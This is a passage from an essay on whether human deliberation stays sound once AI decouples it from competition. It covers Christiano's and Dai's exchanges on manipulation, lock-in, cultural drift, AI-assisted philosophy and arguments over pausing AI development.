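People could instead agree early on not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such rules, or people could divide into communities that each have their own. Christiano thinks they may need to do this fairly soon if they begin to suspect that someone is manipulating the social contract to gain power. But they would have to define what the agreement forbids, and somebody would have to enforce it against people with very capable AI.

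Dai complained in 2021 that a sane civilisation would have large numbers of people working on how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, and that the actual number was approximately zero. The number is no longer that low. In 2023 Micah Carroll and three colleagues surveyed possible definitions of manipulation by AI and found that they depend on the system's incentives, its intent, how hidden the influence is and whether it does harm. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

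But Dai's complaint still holds for the hard cases. The studies in *Science* and *Nature* measured how much people's views changed and how accurate the arguments were. Someone who sends Alice only true statements, chosen from many drafts for their effect, would score well on accuracy and could still lead her to whatever conclusion he liked. A law against deception probably wouldn't cover this either. An agreement between Alice and Bob would have to, and nobody has a test for it that both of them could apply.

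If they separate, they also need a way to come back together. Either may have turned hostile in the meantime, and Christiano thinks it might be very hard to negotiate in good faith with a hostile party until technology has matured. He suggests that they could show each other detailed records of what they did while apart. Each could also join a new community, built for the purpose from people and systems whose origins both sides trust. Both ideas still require trust, since Bob's records come from Bob himself and someone has to vouch for the new community.

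### When the winner is known too early

Alice and Bob could argue in good faith and still run out of time to reach an agreement, because they talk at a human pace while their AI systems compete at full speed. At the beginning neither knows who will end up with more power, so both have reason to agree that the winner will treat the loser with respect. Before they have worked out the terms, it may be obvious that Alice has won. She would then no longer need the agreement to protect her, and they could not go back to not knowing. They could try to compromise quickly, but a precise agreement made in a hurry may take them far from the kind of deliberation they wanted.

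*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper MacAskill co-wrote, illustrates how severe the mismatch could be. If AI compresses a century of technological change into a decade and people do not speed up, it would be like living through the years from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. According to the paper, some solutions, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before this acceleration begins.

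Christiano offers two remedies, which he calls "pretty weird". One is a minimal early pact that puts off the difficult terms but preserves the conditions for a fair bargain. For example, Alice and Bob might promise to isolate themselves from news of the competition until they reach a fuller agreement. This would be hard to keep up. Their AI systems would still have that news, and a question from Alice's AI about how to run a newly captured asteroid would reveal some of it to her. Anyone who got a hint that they were winning would also have a reason to leave the talks.

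Under a different pact, Alice and Bob would wait until long after the competition ends, then divide everything according to a detailed prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never seen the result. Nobody would then have to stay ignorant of it. But this would use AI predictions of people's judgement to make a binding decision, which Revel and Pénigaud warn against for whole societies. Their reason may also apply to two people. The agreement Alice and Bob would have reached could depend on who spoke first or how long they talked, in which case there would be no single right answer to predict.

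The other remedy needs no early agreement. Alice wins, waits for much better technology, and simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. The simulated Bob believes that he is the real winner and may be simulating Alice to decide how well to treat her. If Alice does this carefully enough, she cannot be sure that she isn't the simulation herself. She and the simulated Bob can then bargain without either knowing who really won. The weakness is that nobody can make Alice set this up after she has won, and a winner scrupulous enough to do it might well have treated Bob fairly anyway.

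Christiano has no real solution to this problem, though it worries him less than persuasion does.

### How much time is there?

Christiano came to doubt that people would get even the ten years he had imagined for deliberation, but the value lost by delaying space colonisation is not the main reason for haste. He estimated that each year of delay would lose a billionth of the total value, so a thousand years of deliberation would lose about a millionth. Travel between stars would take so long that starting late would make little difference, unless people were racing to claim the nearest stars on a first-come, first-served basis. He expected people to abandon that rule before they began to colonise.

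Christiano partly had in mind deliberation at computer speed, which would also allow a great deal of bargaining before anyone left the solar system. War could still be a reason to hurry, because if attack turns out to be as strong as defence in space, rivals could burn up the resources they were fighting over. Christiano thought this might be the most likely single reason to agree on everything before leaving. He doubted that anyone could understand space well enough to divide it fairly in advance, and thought it more realistic to agree on a process for deciding later.

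He was much more concerned about destructive technologies on Earth, which would require strong coordination long before any ship left. Alice and Bob would therefore have far less time to reach their first agreements than the distance to the stars suggests.

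## Does thinking stay sound when competition no longer punishes error?

Suppose decoupling works. Alice, Bob and Charlie each have an AI that keeps their property safe, and nobody is manipulating anyone. Christiano still finds this "scary", because what people own no longer depends on how well they think.

Suppose Alice decides that she doesn't care what happens to her resources and never thinks seriously about the question. Bob's community has bad epistemic norms (shared habits for judging claims and evidence), so it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its wealth. Charlie is careless and will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad if he deliberates for long enough. Today, all three would tend to lose ground to people who care more, judge facts better or are more careful. Under full decoupling, they would keep their resources and may spend vast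 amounts on projects that no one really likes.

Competition is a crude check on bad reasoning. It bankrupts firms that misjudge their customers, but a firm with a mistaken idea of justice may do very well. It corrects moral errors only to the extent that people who reason badly about facts also reason badly about what matters. It also couples deliberation to competition, because it works by shifting influence from some people's conclusions to others', so restoring this check completely would mean giving up the proposal.

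AI would probably weaken the competitive penalty for error even if no one tried to decouple deliberation from competition. If a competent AI runs Bob's investments, his strange beliefs about medicine stop costing him money.

### Did competition teach people to think?

In the comments on the 2021 essay, Dai suggested that deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. Today's epistemic norms came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because countries that held them conquered others, or because other countries adopted them to avoid conquest and catch up in living standards. If so, very few people may know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure, and societies that lose that pressure could slide back or drift at random.

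Christiano thought views on this question differ in degree. On the optimistic view, a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out. On a more pessimistic view, nearly everyone goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible. On the most pessimistic view, everyone goes wrong, and humanity has to keep splitting into groups and selecting among them. He saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He allowed that safety and comfort might make it worse, and that communist China, for example, may have changed course only because it was failing to solve basic practical problems. But he pointed out that insecure property and threats of violence are essential to many cases of severe backsliding, and decoupling is supposed to remove both.

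Dai answered that nobody can observe permanent decline in advance, but that he could already see serious decline. In policy discussions where he lived, personal attacks had become normal, and people judged arguments by the speaker's race and sex, a habit he traced to academia. On the other side of American politics, several people close to him were certain that someone had hacked voting machines to steal the 2020 presidential election, and he could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had once trusted with much of his money, feared that the COVID vaccine he was going to get would kill him.

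These are one man's observations over a few years, in a society where people competed as hard as ever for money, office and status. They support the claim that norms can decay, but not that norms would decay faster without competition.

Dai described two ways reasoning could get worse. First, people hold beliefs partly to signal what sort of person they are, much as they choose clothes, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions do. In the past, some groups found effective norms by chance, and competition then spread them. Without competition, it is unclear what would counteract the drift. Second, new technology can unintentionally disrupt old habits, as Dai thought cable news and social media had done. Christiano's slow communities might shut out such technology, but Dai doubted that many people would choose to do so, and these communities might never recover what had been lost before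 they began.

Larks (2022) offers a better comparison, which at least sets a more disciplined environment beside a less disciplined one. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks argues that holding back physical progress could make people worse at moral reasoning, and contrasts universities with private firms. Ideas that Larks calls "woke", and considers largely indifferent to truth, became more entrenched in universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions, than in firms, where most employers and investors care far more about whether someone is productive. But the comparison depends on Larks's own verdict on the ideas, and academics compete fiercely too, so it may show that the kind of competition matters more than the amount.

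Larks argued, against the objection that war and commerce teach people nothing about morality, that practical work trains habits moral philosophy also needs, such as following a chain of logic and staying open to new arguments. Engineering also raises the status of people who have these habits, Larks added. For these reasons, Larks wanted reflection to continue alongside economic growth and the settlement of space. Decoupling allows that growth, but AI systems would do the engineering, so the people deciding what the growth is for would get none of the practice.

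Robin Hanson rejected the idea of a long pause for thought in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) and has since written at length about what he calls cultural drift. He argues that cultures evolve through variation and selection. When there were many small, poor cultures, those with harmful customs died out or copied their neighbours. Rich and peaceful societies rarely fail, and they have grown so alike that selection has little variation to act on, while their norms change faster than before. His main example is the fall in birth rates, and he thinks insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, could eventually outnumber everyone else. Hanson's argument supports Dai on drift but gives little reason to hope that selection would restore good reasoning, because the groups he expects to win would do so by having many children and keeping them in the group, whether or not their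 other beliefs were true.

### Why would anyone still argue?

Dai also asked what would motivate discussion once AI had taken over the competition. People now think and talk largely to show that they are intelligent, loyal or successful, which brings them status, careers, allies and mates. He was unsure what would happen to deliberation without these motives and doubted that its past record was much of a guide.

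People might lose interest, like Alice. A commenter on Larks's essay pointed out that strong altruistic commitment often grows out of desperation about the state of the world. In a world designed to be safe and comfortable, fewer people might form such commitments, and their values might differ as a result.

It seems at least as likely that people would keep competing for status. An AI can earn money for Alice, but she may still want her neighbours' admiration, which will depend partly on the opinions she expresses. Dai has more recently described morality as in large part a status game that people avoid discussing, because admitting that you hold a view for status lowers your status. If he is right, decoupling would remove material competition, which sometimes rewards accuracy, and leave people competing for approval, which rewards accuracy less often.

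### How much is at stake?

Dai estimated that people will lose "easily >50%" of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. He was counting people who never recover from a bad idea, and people who are persuaded of one by others and then ask their AI systems to lock it in.

Christiano guessed a 10% loss from "easy" failures, which the wisest people now living could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy failures but would do little about the hard ones. On these figures, the total loss is 15% with the discipline and 20% without it, so giving it up adds about five percentage points. Decoupling would then be worthwhile if it prevented more than five points of loss elsewhere, by keeping the winners of the competition from determining everyone's values. Neither Christiano nor Dai estimated how much loss it would prevent this way.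 Dai's figure would allow a much larger loss from giving up the discipline, but he did not say how much of the loss competition would prevent.

All these numbers are guesses, and Christiano warned that the categories have fuzzy borders. He thought the problem was about as important as AI alignment but received between a hundredth and a tenth of the investment that alignment did. He would still have given it a lower priority than Dai did.

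Dai says philosophers have not filled the gap since. He published a list of problems in AI alignment that they could work on, and six years later he knew of no concrete results from it. He could name only one professional philosopher who worked closely with alignment researchers, Amanda Askell of Anthropic. He compared the AI companies to a firm trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

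### Mistakes that become permanent

Dai inferred from Christiano's low numbers that he must expect almost everyone to recover from their bad ideas eventually, and asked him what would make that happen. Christiano's remarks on lock-in suggest part of an answer. He thought the avoidable 10% came mainly from people's ability to make a poor view permanent, rather than from ordinary bad thinking. Bob's community loses two hundred years if it believes something foolish for that long and then changes its mind, but it may lose everything it owns if it instructs its AI systems in the first year to preserve the belief and disregard later objections.

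Christiano called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. People usually discuss it in connection with totalitarian governments, but he thought they accounted for only a small part of the risk, and he was unsure whether a global democracy would do better.

Christiano's preferred remedy, which he admits is paternalistic, is to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would otherwise make possible. Society could impose these limits temporarily and relax them once people had shown reasonably high competence. It could also preserve safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. A careful person could replace some of the discipline of competition alone, by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition and asking whether they still endorse those choices. Christiano fears that most people are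 not careful enough to manage without some compulsion.

### Homeschoolers in the year 3000

In 2025 another writer described a future that would test these remedies. In it, AI has not taken over, no small group has seized power, everyone has enough to live on, and governments give people some freedom to shut out the world, but not complete freedom. Even with these worse problems avoided, Christian homeschoolers might still be teaching their children in the year 3000 that the Earth is a few thousand years old.

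Communities would have good reason to shut out the outside world. Today it is worth a skilled manipulator's time to spend months studying a target only if the target is very rich, but with cheap enough AI labour it would be worth doing to everyone. Shutting the world out would also become easy. An AI could write thousands of gripping novels that share a family's values, teach advanced calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. Nobody would need outside qualifications to earn a living. If medicine also abolished ageing, the elders who made the rules would never die and make way for their grandchildren.

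The same could happen in any community that fears what outsiders might do to its beliefs. Such a community could use much the same tools that Christiano wanted for protection against manipulation, since a filter that blocks Bob's propaganda from reaching Alice can also stop Bob's children from learning about geology.

Limiting binding commitments would do little here, because nobody has to make one. In the writer's example, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI tells him that they will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it and lose it if they don't, so he asks how to defend it. The families then keep using AI filters for a thousand years, though they could stop in any week. To prevent this, the authorities would have to regulate what parents let their children read.

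Competition between places to live has a similar weakness, because it depends on people knowing what life is like elsewhere and being free to leave. Larks raised further doubts about migration as a test of a society's quality. A society can be pleasant because it lives at others' expense, and rules to stop any one country from growing too powerful might prevent people from moving to the best one.

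Many of the writer's friends expected such communities to open up eventually, because on reflection their members would want beliefs that fit the evidence. The writer thought these friends assumed everyone else was like them. In the writer's view, most people would keep a belief central to their identity rather than follow a rule such as "believe what you would believe if you were wiser". They would switch to a different AI if theirs told them that their faith was unfounded.

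The writer was not confident in this scenario. The harm would depend on how many people live this way and what they control. If such communities owned little, it would fall mostly on them and their children. But the writer thought it plausible that only people alive at the time of the transition would keep the vote, since otherwise power would go to whoever had the most descendants. In that case, a closed community could remain a voting bloc forever.

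### Could AI correct people's reasoning?

Dai replied to this essay by proposing a different kind of paternalism, in which AI would support people's philosophical reasoning and correct its errors. The AI would use a true theory of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it is done well. Dai hoped such a theory could become about as uncontroversial as the standards of reasoning in mathematics and science, so that nobody would have to impose it.

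The essay's writer doubted this, arguing that many people would judge any such theory by whether it contradicted their existing beliefs, and that only tricks that could persuade them of anything would change their minds. Dai thought people might accept the theory before anyone had worked out its consequences. A second critic suspected that no good metaphilosophy exists. Dai granted that this was possible but found it very strange, because it would mean that even with unlimited time there was no agreed way to tell a good philosophical argument from a bad one. He observed that although many people claim morality is subjective, almost nobody says that this claim is itself subjective.

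Without such a theory, people will find it hard to know when to trust an AI's philosophical advice. Dai describes a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, replies, and replies to those replies that grows exponentially. If every argument invited three replies, ten rounds would produce 59,049 lines of argument. Nobody knows how much of the tree people need to examine for a given problem, and philosophers who have read the same part of it still disagree. AI can extend the tree quickly, but people might then be unable to read it in time and would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion.

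He also expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or programming, because training needs either plenty of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has neither. AI could even slow progress in philosophy if it is better at making bad ideas convincing than at finding good ones. The persuasion experiments described earlier give some reason to take this worry seriously.

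He concludes that AI development should pause, probably for several decades, while people work on metaphilosophy and on enhancing human intelligence. Dai (2026) went further in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, published that July. He argued that the deeper problem is that "humans aren't safe", and that people cannot yet safely build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. In his view, the phrase "long reflection" wrongly implies that they only need more time to think. This directly challenges decoupling, which gives Alice time and safety and mostly trusts her to use them well. One critic answered that most of the human flaws Dai listed would turn out not to be problems when examined, or could be fixed along the way. The exception was humanity's poor record of large-scale coordination, which the critic considered a political problem.

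Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai about these questions, including whether a good future requires people to come to agree on philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. One commenter on his work takes the second view, arguing that trade between people with different values, together with ordinary politics, might secure 80 to 90% of the future's value without a complete theory of philosophy. The commenter also objects to justifying a pause that would require great sacrifices by citing a problem defined so broadly that it may have no solution.

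Others think AI could do the philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, considers this reasonably likely but not guaranteed, and agrees that the main difficulty is that nobody can check most of the answers. A commenter argued more strongly for handing the work to AI. If AI systems match the best human philosophers on familiar problems, the commenter saw no reason to expect them to make worse mistakes than people would on new ones. The commenter added that the people who will actually make the decisions fall well below that standard.

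Dai replied that different AI systems might tell different people different things, and wondered what Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, would tell Musk about philosophy. Another Forethought discussion raised the possibility that people would train AI out of any moral conclusion they found weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

William MacAskill agrees with Dai that a great deal is at stake. He has estimated that the expected value of a future in which humanity survives is only 5 to 10% of what it could be. But he wants a pause later, when AI has reached about human level and can help. He argues that each doubling of the delay adds at most about as much value as the previous doubling. Going from six months to a year would therefore be worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty, and it would be far easier to achieve.

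Dai answered by supposing that the chance of solving a problem after a pause of x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). This chance starts at 50%, reaches 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if four such problems must all be solved, and success on one does not affect the others, the overall chance is the fourth power of the chance for one: about 6% at the start, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. The second decade now adds slightly more than the first, while extending the pause from six months to a year adds only about one percentage point.

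The formula is an illustration, and it assumes that failing at any one problem loses nearly all the value. If institutions could save most of the value even when the philosophy goes wrong, the case for a very long pause would be much weaker. Dai also rejects the idea that people must choose between pausing now and pausing later, because an early pause would set a precedent and give people time to make AI better at philosophy, and so more useful during a later pause.
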